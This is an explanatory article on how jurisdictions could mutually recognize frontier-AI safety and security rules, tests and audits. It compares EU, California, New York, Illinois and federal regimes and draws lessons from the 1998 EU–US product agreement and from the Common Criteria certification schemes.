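# Mutual recognition of AI safety and security rules between jurisdictions

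## What mutual recognition is and which AI rules it could cover

Under mutual recognition, two jurisdictions each accept compliance with the other's rules, or the other's test results, in place of their own. Governments have used it mainly in trade. For example, a laboratory in the exporting country tests a radio or a medical device, and the importing country admits the product without testing it again. Since 2025, the European Union and three US states have enacted or begun to apply safety and security duties for developers of frontier models, the general-purpose AI models near the limit of current capability. A developer usually offers the same model in all these places, so several authorities now have reason to make the same checks.

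### One model, several authorities

For example, Anthropic, the US developer of the Claude models, released Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 in September 2026. They are one model with two levels of safeguards. In Europe, its subsidiary Anthropic Ireland is the model's legal provider and answers to the AI Office, the European Commission department that supervises general-purpose AI models. In California, the company must publish a frontier AI framework explaining how it assesses and limits catastrophic risk, and must send confidential risk summaries to the state's Office of Emergency Services. From January 2027, it will also have to file with state agencies in New York and Illinois. The federal government has no comparable law, but its Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests frontier models under voluntary agreements with developers, including Anthropic.

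Anthropic has already removed some of the repetition itself. Its *Sharing our compliance framework for California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act* (2025) announced a single document that would serve California's law "and other regulatory requirements". Its *System Card* (2026) for the September model lists the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (the "EU Code" from here on) among these requirements. The EU Code is a voluntary way for a developer to show that it complies with the EU AI Act.

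However, each authority assesses the same framework against its own law, and its conclusion does not bind the others. If the AI Office found Anthropic's approach to biological risk adequate, California's Attorney General could still seek penalties over the same text.

Recognition would reduce this second layer of work. One audit of the company's procedures could serve two states, and one set of capability tests could serve two governments. The company would still have to run the tests and guard the model. The financial savings are hard to judge because the New York and Illinois laws have not taken effect yet. Governments might gain as much as developers, because few people can test a frontier model well. The EU Code even excuses a developer that cannot find an adequate outside evaluator, according to *Toward a Federal Framework* from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington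 think tank.

### Four things a government can accept from abroad

Suppose a laboratory in the United States tests a new model on a set of virology problems and records how many it solves. A European government could accept any of four things: the score, the laboratory as a qualified tester, the laboratory's conclusion that the developer has complied with a rule, or the American rule behind that conclusion. The same choices arise between two US states, or between a state and the federal government, so "foreign" here also covers law from another jurisdiction within the same country.

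Harmonization and equivalence decisions are two related tools. Harmonization means making jurisdictions' rules the same or closely similar. In an equivalence decision, one government unilaterally finds that foreign rules protect well enough to stand in for its own, and it can withdraw that finding.

A government that accepts only the raw score from another country's test commits to very little. Its own officials still decide whether the test's virology problems measure the right risk, what score is too high and whether the developer's safeguards suffice. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute could use a hacking test result from CAISI, its US counterpart, in its own assessment of a model. The two countries would need a shared understanding of the test, but they would not have to harmonize their laws or find them equivalent.

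CAISI has results of this kind to offer. By May 2026 it had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models. Developers often give it versions with safeguards reduced or removed, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, a notice from its parent agency, NIST. This lets CAISI test what a model can do when safeguards don't make it refuse. Foreign testers cannot count on the same access. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) relayed a Politico report that the White House had asked both companies to withhold new models from British testers until US authorities had examined them. Before a model's release, an institute in that position may have to rely on an American score or go without one. It may also have to accept the score without being able to check it, since CAISI's agreements allow testing in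 classified settings.

A government that accepts the competence of the laboratory goes further, because it lets a foreign body run the tests that domestic law requires. Trade law has a settled vocabulary for this:

- Conformity assessment is the testing, inspection or certification that shows that a product or process meets a rule.
- A notified body is an independent organization with authority to carry out conformity assessment under EU product law.
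- A mutual recognition agreement (MRA) is a treaty under which each side accepts tests and certificates from bodies in the other's territory, usually against the importing side's rules.

An AI example would be an American evaluator, approved by a US agency, that tests a model for the AI Office under the EU Code. Article 39 of the EU AI Act provides for foreign assessors in roughly this way. The two sides' laws can differ considerably, as long as the evaluator can work to both. The accepting government judges the evaluator's skill and independence rather than the foreign law as a whole. Illinois has set some criteria that another government could borrow. According to METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models and summarizes the laws on them, a large developer's auditor there must be competent in frontier model safety, have no financial interest in the developer, and receive pay that doesn't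 depend on the findings.

A finding of compliance is the conclusion that a developer has met a rule, and its usefulness abroad depends on which rule was applied. If an American auditor concluded that a developer had met the EU Code, the AI Office could accept that conclusion without changing the European rule. If the auditor applied an American law, the AI Office would be accepting that law as well as the conclusion, and would first need harmonized rules or a judgment that the American and European rules were equivalent. Small differences in wording can matter. New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires a large developer to describe "in detail" how it handles each topic in its framework. The California statute, as published by the legislative archive AGORA in *California SB 53* (2025), lacks those two words. A finding that a framework satisfies California's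 law would therefore not fully settle whether it satisfies New York's.

Findings also differ in what the auditor examined. From 2028 New York could, for example, accept an Illinois auditor's conclusion that a developer had followed its published framework. This would be a compliance audit, an independent check that the developer followed required procedures. In an external evaluation, by contrast, people independent of the developer test the model's dangerous capabilities or its safeguards. As METR reads the Illinois law, the auditor has no duty to assess whether a model is safe, so New York would learn little from the audit about whether the framework was adequate.

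Accepting the foreign rule is the largest step. The domestic rule remains law but no longer applies to developers who follow the foreign one. California's law has a narrow clause of this type, which lets a developer report incidents under a federal rule that the state has approved. OpenAI has proposed going much further and counting adherence to the EU Code as compliance in California. Acceptance is a substitute for harmonization, since developers follow only one of the two rules and neither text has to change. But it requires the same judgment as an equivalence decision, that the other side's rules protect well enough. When two governments make that judgment about each other's rules and bind themselves to it, the result is mutual recognition of rules.

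Accepting another jurisdiction's test results has different consequences from accepting its rules. For example, the EU Code requires signatories to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, as well as risks from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. METR's comparison shows no such item on California's list. If the AI Office accepted a Californian laboratory's measurements of how well a model manipulates people, the European duty to assess manipulation would still apply. If the EU accepted compliance with California's law in place of the Code, a developer could skip that assessment. A government that accepts a foreign rule also accepts any changes the foreign legislature later makes to it, unless it has kept a way to withdraw.

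### Harmonization, equivalence and preemption in current AI law

American states have so far done more to harmonize their AI rules than to recognize each other's. New York rewrote its RAISE Act to bring it closer to California's SB 53. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes how the state dropped a definition of "large" developers based on computing power and adopted California's test of more than $500 million in annual revenue. New York also cut the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. California has a mechanism for harmonizing its law with federal rules. Each year its Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the law's definitions, and must align them with federal ones where that fits the law's purposes.

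After Illinois passed an act similar to California's and New York's, *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, called the three laws "substantially harmonized" and treated them as a de facto national standard. This describes the texts fairly but leaves out the authorities that enforce them. New York's duties apply in addition to those under any other law, so a developer that has satisfied California must still file separately with New York and answer to its Attorney General. Similar texts do not create mutual recognition, but they make it easier to justify, because a finding under one law addresses nearly the same question that another law raises.

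The literature often blurs this distinction. *Aiming for AI Interoperability* (Faveri, Shank and colleagues, 2025) defines regulatory interoperability as intentional overlap and consistency between rules, and treats harmonization as effectively the same concept. Its expected benefits include less "regulatory venue shopping", where a company picks the jurisdiction whose rules suit it best. Harmonization should reduce such shopping, since companies have less to choose between. Accepting foreign rules can increase it, however, because if a government accepts several foreign rules that differ in strictness, a developer can choose the mildest. Using one term for both approaches therefore hides a difference in their risks.

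California's clause on federal incident rules is closer to an equivalence decision than to mutual recognition. The state's emergency office alone decides whether the federal rule is at least substantially equivalent, and it must revoke its approval if that stops being true. The federal government owes California nothing in return. This one-sided approach lets the accepting government act without a treaty and withdraw without breaching one, but it gives developers less certainty.

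Preemption also removes duplication, but by displacing state law with federal law, so that developers face only one rule. According to CSIS, the Trump administration has asked Congress for a light national framework that would preempt state AI laws. Illinois has similarly shut out local rules by making frontier models a matter for the state alone. With mutual recognition, California would keep its law and could return to enforcing it, an option it would lose under preemption until Congress changed the federal law or a court struck it down.

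### The AI rules in question

AI security requirements are the controls that governments place on developing and releasing frontier models: risk assessment, model testing, protection of model weights, audits and incident reports. They include ordinary cybersecurity rules, which protect a company's computers and data from intruders, but also cover what the model itself might do, such as helping someone make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Official language has moved toward this broader meaning of security, as when Britain's AI Safety Institute became the AI Security Institute. CSIS finds that nearly all the frameworks it compared contain both safety and security duties, however they are labelled.

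Model weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine how a model turns an input into an output. Anyone who copies them can run the model without the developer's permission and can try to strip out its safeguards, so a theft in one country is a problem for every country. A European regulator may have no practical way to inspect an American data center that holds the weights, which makes relying on someone else's inspection more tempting than it is for a household appliance.

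Lawmakers mostly decide which AI models a rule covers by the amount of computing used to train them. The unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation. The laws count total operations, not operations per second, which has nearly the same abbreviation. California, New York and Illinois set their threshold at 10^26, the figure in President Biden's rescinded executive order on AI (DLA Piper, 2025). Reaching it would take about 116 days with 10,000 chips that each sustained 10^15 operations per second. The same chips would reach the EU's threshold of 10^25 in under 12 days. California's total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer cannot stay below the threshold by counting only the first training run.

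In May 2026 the research group Epoch AI listed about fifteen models between the thresholds of 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP and three above 10^26, according to CSIS. The count of three is a poor guide to which companies the state laws cover, because it includes no Anthropic model, yet Anthropic publishes a framework to comply with California's law. Still, a developer whose largest model falls between the thresholds must file reports in the EU but not in California, so the AI Office would have no Californian documents to accept for it.

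| Regime | Whom it covers | Binding or voluntary | Who enforces | Since when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, duties for the most advanced general-purpose models | Providers of models above 10^25 FLOP on the EU market; the AI Office can add or exempt models | Binding | AI Office | Duties since 2 August 2025; enforcement powers from 2 August 2026 |
| EU Code, Safety and Security chapter | Developers that sign, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI | Voluntary way to comply with the Act | AI Office, through the Act | August 2025 |
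| California SB 53 | Developers of models above 10^26 FLOP; most duties only with revenue above $500 million | Binding | State Attorney General | 1 January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | As in California | Binding | State Attorney General; an office in the Department of Financial Services administers the act | From 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As in California | Binding | State Attorney General | From 1 January 2027; framework and audit duties from 1 January 2028 |
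| Federal testing by CAISI | Developers with agreements: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI | Voluntary | Nobody | First agreements August 2024; three more in May 2026 |

The European Commission (2025) tells providers that they can rely on the EU Code's Safety and Security chapter to comply with the Act's duties on systemic risk, the Act's term for the large-scale dangers of the most advanced models. But under the *Code of Practice* (2025) itself, adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance. A developer that followed a harmonized standard, meaning a European technical standard linked to a particular EU law, would instead be presumed to comply. Companies may also stay outside the Code, as Meta has, and prove compliance by other adequate means. A foreign government that treated a signature on the Code as full compliance would be giving it more legal weight than the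 EU does.

Federal testing is harder to fit into a recognition agreement because it isn't based on a rule. CAISI concentrates on cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). An executive order of June 2026 added a framework through which developers may give the government access to certain models for up to 30 days before releasing them to trusted partners. Taft's *President Trump Signs Executive Order Seeking Government Review of AI Models* notes that the order also disclaims any mandatory licensing. Other governments could accept CAISI's scores, or its competence as a tester, but its tests don't establish that a developer has complied with any rule.

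Illinois will be the first state to produce independent audit findings regularly. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) identifies the annual independent audit as the state's significant step beyond California and New York. Those two states require a developer to disclose how far it used outside evaluators, but they don't require it to use any. Another government would therefore receive from them mainly the developer's own account of its work, with a penalty if that account is materially false. The EU Code calls for outside evaluation of new models, with exceptions, and for a report to the AI Office before release, so the AI Office will hold test evidence that California and New York may never see.

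## Product safety: the EU–US agreement of 1998

Governments have decades of experience with recognition for ordinary goods such as liqueurs, radios and medicines. Inside the European Union, a company that lawfully sells a product in one member state can normally sell it in all the others. The EU's 1998 treaty with the United States was more limited. Each side kept its own rules but agreed to accept the other's testing and inspection. The treaty covered six sectors, and its results ranged from routine use to complete failure.

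### Recognition inside the European Union

The EU's internal principle of mutual recognition comes from the European Court of Justice's judgment of February 1979 in *Case 120/78*, which lawyers call Cassis de Dijon. German authorities had refused to let an importer sell a French blackcurrant liqueur of that name because it contained less than the 25% alcohol that German law required for such drinks. The court held that Germany could not apply this minimum to drinks lawfully made and marketed in another member state.

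Under the judgment, a member state may still keep out a product that is lawful elsewhere if it needs its own rule to serve an important public interest, such as health or consumer protection. Germany tried to use this exception, arguing among other things that weaker spirits made people more tolerant of alcohol. The court answered that German shops already sold many weak drinks, and that a label stating the alcohol content would inform buyers well enough. The importing government therefore has to justify its rule, and a court can reject a weak justification.

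Governments often have a strong justification for refusing dangerous products. One that requires a guard on every power saw, for example, has good reason to refuse saws without one, so the Cassis principle alone would let many member states keep out each other's machinery. From 1985 the EU therefore harmonized the essential safety requirements for whole classes of product and left the technical detail to harmonized standards. Member states that enforce the same essential requirements have little reason to refuse each other's saws.

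Common rules also helped where national rules differed but provided the same level of safety. In a proposal on machinery, the European Commission (2000) gave the example of construction hoists that carry people. Differences between national rules on these hoists obstructed trade, though they did not necessarily lead to different levels of safety. National certification systems also differed.

### How the 1998 agreement works

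The EU and the United States had no shared court and few shared requirements, so their *Agreement on Mutual Recognition between the European Community and the United States* (1998) was more modest than Cassis. They signed it in London in May, and it took effect on 1 December. A general text sets out the procedures, and six annexes apply them to telecommunications equipment, electromagnetic compatibility (whether a device's emissions disturb other devices), electrical safety, recreational boats, pharmaceutical manufacturing and medical devices.

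Unless an annex provides otherwise, neither side accepts the other's standards or treats them as equivalent. An American laboratory tests and certifies a radio transmitter bound for Europe against European requirements, and a European laboratory uses American requirements for one bound for the United States.

Each laboratory's own government first designates it as competent. For telecommunications, NIST and the Federal Communications Commission do this in the United States, and national ministries and agencies do it in Europe. The designating authority sends its proposal to the other side, which has 60 days to confirm or oppose it. The other side can oppose it only with documented evidence about the laboratory's competence or compliance. Once the laboratory is on the list, the authority that designated it must keep auditing it.

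Removing a laboratory is easier than adding one. A government that doubts a listed laboratory gives its reasons in writing, and the laboratory can answer them or correct the fault. A committee for the sector then has ten days to settle the matter. If it fails, the agreement's Joint Committee has another ten. The Joint Committee decides unanimously, with one vote for each side, but if it reaches no decision, the challenging side can insist on suspension. So one government can stop relying on a foreign laboratory within about three weeks, even if the other government still trusts it. Certificates issued before the suspension normally remain valid, although a regulator may reject them on grounds such as health or safety.

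The importing side has other protections. Its regulators can recall or ban a certified product that endangers people or breaks the rules, as long as they explain the action to the other side within 15 days. Each government must normally give 60 days' notice of relevant changes in its law. Neither has to accept results from a third country merely because the other has an agreement with that country. An AI agreement without this last protection could oblige a government to accept tests from evaluators in a country it had never assessed.

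The procedures worked in two sectors, electromagnetic compatibility and telecommunications. The EC-US Joint Committee's *Decision No 15/2002* (2002) added a laboratory to the electromagnetic compatibility list, and its *Decision No 23/2003* (2003) withdrew one from both sectors' lists. NIST is still the notifying authority for American laboratories that want to certify products for the EU in these sectors.

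### Why the electrical safety annex failed

In the United States, most electrical equipment in workplaces needs approval from a laboratory that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) has recognized. The laboratory, which must be independent of the manufacturer, tests a sample before the product goes on sale and then inspects the factory, typically two to four times a year. In the EU, the manufacturer of similar equipment can itself declare that the product meets the requirements. It keeps a technical file to support the declaration, and public authorities check products already on the market.

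As a result, the annex offered much more to European exporters than to American ones. Europeans could have met compulsory American requirements through a laboratory at home. American manufacturers could already sell in Europe on their own declaration, so a report from an American laboratory mattered mainly if a European authority challenged the product.

Under the annex, a European authority would assess a laboratory using OSHA's procedures, including a visit, and send OSHA the complete file. OSHA would rely on that visit but could still object to the laboratory after reading the file. Once on the list, the laboratory would have the same status as one that OSHA had recognized itself.

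OSHA did not accept this division of work. According to the European Commission's *Forslag til Rådets afgørelse om suspension af EU's forpligtelser* (2002), the Danish text of its proposal to suspend the annex, OSHA insisted that its regulations allowed only OSHA to assess European laboratories on site. It held that the treaty just made those laboratories eligible to apply to its ordinary program. A European laboratory would then have gained almost nothing from the annex, and might have paid both its own government and OSHA for an assessment.

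The negotiators had some warning of this. The annex recorded that OSHA would "consider regulatory and legislative changes" to support the agreement, but the annex could take effect without them. The negotiators had also agreed that the telecommunications and electromagnetic compatibility annexes would become fully operational only once OSHA had accepted a representative number of laboratories under the electrical annex. This gave the United States a reason to make the electrical annex work, but it did not change OSHA's position, and laboratories in the other two sectors gained recognition anyway.

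By October 2002, almost four years after the agreement took effect, no European laboratory had been recognized under the electrical annex. OSHA had recognized one German-designated laboratory, but through its own procedure. In January 2003 the EU's member governments suspended their side of the annex. The Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 21 January 2003 suspending the Community obligations* (2003) gave two main reasons: the United States had not followed the agreed procedure, and it had not maintained the legal authority OSHA needed to rely on European assessments.

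The European Commission chose suspension over termination because the EU could quickly reverse a suspension. Terminating one annex could also have ended the whole agreement, unless both sides agreed on how to amend it. Most of the European industry associations the Commission consulted wanted to keep even the unused annex, as a tool for wider cooperation with American regulators.

This account largely reflects the European side. OSHA later explained its general approach in *Nationally Recognized Testing Laboratories; Supplier's Declaration of Conformity* (2010), which rejected a different European request, that it accept manufacturers' own declarations of conformity. By law, OSHA's safety rules must give workers a high degree of protection, and it needs substantial evidence before it changes them. It cannot recall or ban unsafe products, so it depends heavily on checks before sale. Its staff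 also visit every recognized laboratory once a year.

These are good reasons to insist on independent testing, but weaker ones for OSHA to make every visit itself, since the 1998 annex would have kept both the independent laboratory and the American standard. The question was whether a European authority could judge a laboratory as carefully as OSHA did, and the two sides never agreed on how to find out. The Commission proposed several confidence-building measures, but OSHA rejected them all. The Commission considered OSHA's own proposals contrary to the agreement.

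The notice also shows how much a safety rule can depend on the institutions that enforce it. OSHA spent about $1 million a year on its laboratory program. It estimated that policing manufacturers' declarations would cost about $360 million a year, when its entire budget was $558 million. If OSHA had accepted the European rule without funding inspectors to enforce it, the rule would have protected American workers less than it protects workers in Europe.

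Twenty years after the suspension, Orgalim (2023), which represents European technology manufacturers, called for a new agreement on machinery and electrical equipment under which OSHA could recognize a significant number of European laboratories. At the time, OSHA required approval for 37 categories of product.

### How pharmaceutical inspections came to work

The pharmaceutical annex concerned public inspectorates instead of private laboratories. Inspectors visit medicine factories to check good manufacturing practice, meaning the methods, facilities and controls that keep each batch at the required quality. Without recognition, both Irish inspectors and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may inspect a factory in Ireland that exports to the United States. Under the annex, the FDA would normally accept the Irish report.

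Before that could happen, each side had to find the other's inspectorates equivalent. The European Community and United States defined this as being comparable enough for an inspection report to show whether a factory met the relevant requirements. The inspectorates could use different procedures, but they needed powers to enter factories and remove products from sale, safeguards against conflicts of interest, and enough trained staff. They also needed "a demonstrated pattern of consistent performance", so a suitable law alone was not enough.

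The agreement allowed three years for this work, until the end of 2001. The two sides were to exchange reports, train inspectors together and carry out joint inspections, as far as their resources allowed. This was a large task for the FDA, which had to assess authorities in 15 member states. The period ended without general recognition, and the annex went largely unused for more than a decade. Meanwhile the EU grew to 28 members, so the FDA had more inspectorates to assess.

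Two changes revived it. In 2012 Congress explicitly authorized the FDA to make agreements recognizing foreign inspections of drug factories. In 2014 the FDA began observing the EU's existing audits, in which officials from some European countries examine another country's inspectorate. It first observed British and Norwegian auditors examining Sweden's inspectorate, and by March 2017 it had observed 14 audits. This let the FDA see how inspectors worked, and how strictly their European colleagues judged them, without building a separate audit program for every country. The EU assessed the FDA in return, and in June 2017 the Commission confirmed that the FDA's inspections were equivalent to European ones.

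The revised annex took effect on 1 November 2017. The FDA first recognized eight national inspectorates and added others as it completed its assessments, until the list covered all 28 member states in July 2019. That was about five years after the first observed audit and more than 20 years after the original agreement.

The revision ended most duplicate routine inspections of factories that make human medicines. Either side can still inspect a factory in the other's territory when it sees a reason to. Since July 2019, European importers have not had to retest batches from the United States if the manufacturer has carried out the required tests there. The arrangement saves companies money and frees public inspectors to visit factories in countries where neither side has a trusted partner. AI authorities are also short of qualified testers and could benefit in the same way.

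### What laboratory accreditation shows

A government can rely on accreditation instead of inspecting every foreign laboratory itself. In accreditation, a specialist body checks that a laboratory is competent to perform particular tests. Most accreditation bodies assess testing laboratories against the same international standard, ISO/IEC 17025.

The International Laboratory Accreditation Cooperation (ILAC) created a system for accreditation bodies to recognize one another. Experts from several bodies visit another body and watch how it assesses laboratories. If it passes, it can sign ILAC's mutual recognition arrangement, whose members agree to treat laboratories accredited by any of them as equally competent. A regulator in Canada can then have some confidence in a test report from Japan without knowing the laboratory.

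Accreditation is evidence that the laboratory has suitable staff, equipment and methods for the tests on its certificate. It does not show that the product is safe, that the tests cover the right hazards, or that the factory will keep making products like the sample. For AI, accreditation itself is difficult, because an accreditation body needs an agreed test method before it can judge whether an evaluator applies it well.

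ILAC's arrangement also leaves governments free to refuse laboratories accredited under it. When a commenter suggested using such laboratories, OSHA replied that it would first have to determine whether they were as effective as those OSHA itself recognized. It was also unwilling to give up factory inspections, which the proposal left out.

However, OSHA accepts foreign testing in a more limited way. With OSHA's approval, a laboratory it has recognized may use test reports from laboratories in an international scheme for electrical products. The recognized laboratory remains responsible for certifying the product and for follow-up inspections. A European laboratory can therefore do much of the testing for an American approval but cannot grant it. This gives manufacturers part of what the electrical annex promised without requiring OSHA to trust a foreign government's judgment.

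### What had to exist before recognition worked

The electrical and pharmaceutical annexes belonged to the same treaty, so their results differed mostly because of the agencies carrying them out. OSHA believed that its regulations prevented it from relying on a European visit. The FDA had clear authority from Congress by the time its annex succeeded, and its staff had watched European auditors at work. It also had more to gain, because recognition let it send its inspectors elsewhere. Two cases are too few to show which factor mattered most. But an AI agency whose law requires it to test a model itself would be in OSHA's position, even if its government had signed a recognition agreement.

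Accepting another side's rules has required more preparation than accepting its tests. The European Community and United States (2004) did rely on the equivalence of their rules in an agreement on marine equipment. Both sides were already committed to the work of the International Maritime Organization, the United Nations agency through which governments agree on shipping safety. The European Commission's *Agreements on Conformity Assessment and Acceptance of Industrial Products* (2004) describes another route, in which a partner country first aligns its product laws and testing institutions with the EU's. The EU Code and the American state laws on frontier AI have no comparable common source.

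There is little direct evidence on whether the 1998 agreement made products more or less safe. There is none from the electrical annex, because no European laboratory ever worked under it. The closest figures concern the EU's system of manufacturers' declarations. A network of inspection authorities around the Baltic Sea reported that about two thirds of the products they examined had faults, and that 5–10% had faults serious enough to endanger consumers. OSHA cited these figures but called them anecdotal because the report did not explain its method. The figures also do not measure the effect of recognition, which would have kept American standards and independent testing in place.

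For medicines, the audits compared how inspectorates worked, which is an indirect measure of safety. A direct test would compare defects and recalls from the same factories before and after duplicate inspections stopped. That would be difficult because serious defects are rare and inspectors now spend their time differently. The case that recognition preserved safety therefore depends on the quality of the audits and on each side's right to send its own inspectors back.

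## Security certificates: Common Criteria and device labels

The 1998 agreement left the European Union and the United States with separate requirements for the same product. For the security of computer products, governments instead wrote one method of examination, the Common Criteria, and then agreed to accept certificates that other governments issued under it. About 30 countries belong to that arrangement, but since 2014 its members have generally had to recognize only the two lowest of seven levels of scrutiny. A smaller European group continued to accept much deeper examinations, especially for chips in passports and identity cards.

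### What a certificate covers

The Common Criteria are an international standard for evaluating the security of products such as operating systems, network switches and smart cards. Europe, the United States and Canada previously had separate criteria, so a vendor could need several evaluations for one product. An early introduction from the Common Criteria project described the new text as an alignment of these criteria that "opens the way to worldwide mutual recognition of evaluation results".

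Each evaluation begins with a security target, in which the vendor states which threats the product should resist and how. A protection profile sets such requirements for a whole type of product. For example, AppSW-iTC's *cPP APP SW* (2022), which companies, agencies, laboratories and academics wrote together, covers application software. Its functional requirements describe what the software must do, and its assurance requirements describe the evidence an evaluator needs. A vendor can base its security target on a protection profile but doesn't have to.

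An independent laboratory examines the product, and a certification body reviews the laboratory's work and issues the certificate. The security target and an evaluation report must accompany the certificate, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Certified products*. Buyers need these documents because the certificate covers only the claims in the security target. If a firewall's security target omits remote administration, the laboratory may never test that function, and the firewall can still earn a certificate. The Centre's *Common Criteria* page warns that certification is neither an endorsement nor a warranty.

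Seven evaluation assurance levels (EALs) set how closely the laboratory examines a product. Each level includes the requirements of the one below and adds more. ISO's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026) defines such packages of requirements.

| Level | Official name | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| EAL1 | Functionally tested | The evaluator tests the product's functions and searches for publicly known weaknesses |
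| EAL2 | Structurally tested | The developer supplies a basic design and its own test results; the evaluator repeats some tests and looks for new weaknesses |
| EAL3 | Methodically tested and checked | The developer tests more thoroughly and shows how it protects its development sites |
| EAL4 | Methodically designed, tested and reviewed | The evaluator examines a detailed design and source code, and assumes a more capable attacker |
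| EAL5 | Semiformally designed and tested | The developer describes the design in a structured notation; the product must resist a moderately capable attacker |
| EAL6 | Semiformally verified design and tested | The developer supplies a mathematical model of the security policy; the product must resist a highly capable attacker |
| EAL7 | Formally verified design and tested | The developer specifies the design mathematically; the evaluator repeats all of the developer's tests |

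At level 1, a laboratory examining a network switch reads the manuals and a description of the interfaces, installs the switch as the manuals instruct, and checks that the security functions behave as the vendor claims. It then searches public sources for weaknesses in similar products and tests the switch for those that might apply. The developer does not have to hand over source code or internal test results.

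A passport chip at level 5 gets a much closer examination. Evaluators study its design and source code, and check the sites where the company develops and makes it. They also attack samples in the laboratory. For example, they may measure the chip's power use to work out a secret key, or fire a laser at the circuit to make it skip a password check. They rate each successful attack by the time, expertise, inside knowledge, samples and equipment it took. The chip fails if the kind of attacker assumed in the evaluation could have carried out any of these attacks.

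On 1 June 2026, the United States certified the software of a Juniper network switch at EAL1, and France certified software for an identity chip at "EAL4+", where the plus sign marks extra requirements from higher levels. Both certificates are listed in sec-certs' *Common Criteria*, a database of nearly 7,000 certificates. The American certificate lasts two years and the French one five.

### Why general recognition fell from level 4 to level 2

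The first Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement (CCRA), from May 2000, covered certificates up to level 4. A narrower version replaced it in September 2014. *Recognition of CC (Common Criteria) certificates in the context of the CCRA*, by Germany's federal cybersecurity agency (BSI), explains that the new version covers two main groups of product certificates. The first group goes up to level 2, with an optional addition on how the vendor repairs flaws. The second consists of certificates based on a collaborative protection profile, which vendors, laboratories and government agencies from several countries write together.

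A certificate that claims level 3 or higher without a joint profile counts as level 2 for recognition, according to Common Criteria's *Certified Products*. Suppose France certifies a passport chip at level 5 without one. Canada must accept only that the chip has passed the equivalent of a level 2 evaluation. Canadian officials may read the French report and trust the rest of it, but the arrangement does not require them to. The more thorough French evaluation still protects people who carry the passport, but the chip's maker has no guarantee that other governments will recognize it beyond level 2.

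Joint profiles can include requirements up to level 4, but their requirements are often much lower. CCRA members' process for checking a profile's test instructions applies only to profiles up to level 2, according to Common Criteria's *Collaborative Protection Profiles (cPP) and Supporting Documents (SD)*. One Common Criteria module, for unlocking a device with biometric data such as a fingerprint, is at level 1.

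The main argument for the narrower rule is that a level 4 certificate could mean different things in different countries. Under the general method, evaluators decide which parts of the source code to focus on and which attacks to try. A skilled team might find a flaw that a weaker team would miss, yet both could issue the same certificate. A government that received the certificate would have trouble telling which team had done the work.

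Joint profiles reduce this discretion by prescribing the tests. The supporting document from ND iTC (2025), the international group for network devices, sets out how to evaluate products such as routers and switches. To check a limit on failed logins, for example, an evaluator sets the limit, enters wrong passwords until reaching it, and then confirms that the right password no longer works. Two competent laboratories should get the same result from the same device. Vendors also know in advance what the evaluation will involve, so they can predict its cost and length more easily.

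The argument for keeping level 4 is that attackers can exploit weaknesses that prescribed tests don't cover. A prescribed login test will find a missing lockout, but it may not find a coding error that lets someone bypass the login page. Source code review gives an evaluator a better chance of finding such errors. Profile authors can add a test once a weakness becomes known, but that comes too late for products that already have certificates.

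The revision therefore gave up some depth for results that governments could compare. No defect or break-in figures show whether buyers ended up with safer products. A fair comparison would need similar products that had gone through both kinds of evaluation, but vendors seldom pay for both.

The CCRA has safeguards besides the cap. Common Criteria's *Members of the CCRA* divides members into authorizing members, which issue certificates, and consuming members, which only accept them. A country that wants to issue certificates must first let existing members watch it evaluate and certify a product, much as the FDA watched European auditors before relying on them. Recognition also normally ends after five years, when the certificate moves to an archive unless someone has extended it.

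Countries without testing capacity can join as consumers. Cyprus did so in August 2025, according to Common Criteria's *News and Events*. *EUCC vs CCRA SOGIS*, a comparison by the testing company Applus+ Laboratories, counts 31 member countries.

### Deeper recognition in Europe

European governments had a separate agreement under the Senior Officials Group Information Systems Security, or SOG-IS. Eight countries had signed its third version when it took effect in April 2010: Finland, France, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway, Spain, Sweden and the United Kingdom. According to BSI, they recognized certificates up to level 4 for IT products in general, and only five had certification bodies that qualified at the start.

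SOG-IS members agreed to accept each other's certificates above level 4 only in specified "technical domains". *International Agreements*, from the French cybersecurity agency ANSSI, lists two: smart cards and similar devices, and hardware devices with security boxes (equipment whose casing protects the electronics inside). In these domains, the other members accept French certificates up to level 7.

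Much of the demand for such depth comes from passports. A passport or identity card usually stays in use for ten years, and border officers in other countries rely on its chip. *The new paradigm of security certification* (2020), by the digital security industry's trade association Eurosmart, describes how governments use SOG-IS certification to show that the chip's software is secure. A weak evaluation in one country could let forged or altered documents through another country's border, so each government has a direct interest in the quality of the others' laboratories.

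The members made deep evaluations comparable by writing shared methods for them. One document explains how to rate attacks on smart cards on a common scale, though evaluators still use judgment. Others cover chip architecture and products that combine a certified chip with new software. These documents are now mandatory under the European Common Criteria-based cybersecurity certification scheme (EUCC), which succeeded SOG-IS. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, lists new versions of several documents that came with a December 2025 amendment.

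According to the EUCC regulation, as reproduced by Lexaris, the scheme builds on the SOG-IS agreement. SOG-IS certificates had force because governments had signed that agreement, whereas EU law requires all 27 member states to recognize an EUCC certificate. The scheme has two levels, "substantial" and "high", which depend on how capable an attacker the evaluators assume. Certification bodies that issue certificates at the high level must also be reviewed by their counterparts in other member states.

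Private companies can also issue EUCC certificates, with closer state control at the high level. Under the terms in *Combitech EUCC Services* (Staaf, 2025), the Swedish certifier Combitech needs prior approval from the national authority to issue high-level certificates. Its *Current certifications* page lists products ranging from Kyocera office printers at level 2 to a Saab gateway for exchanging information at level 4.

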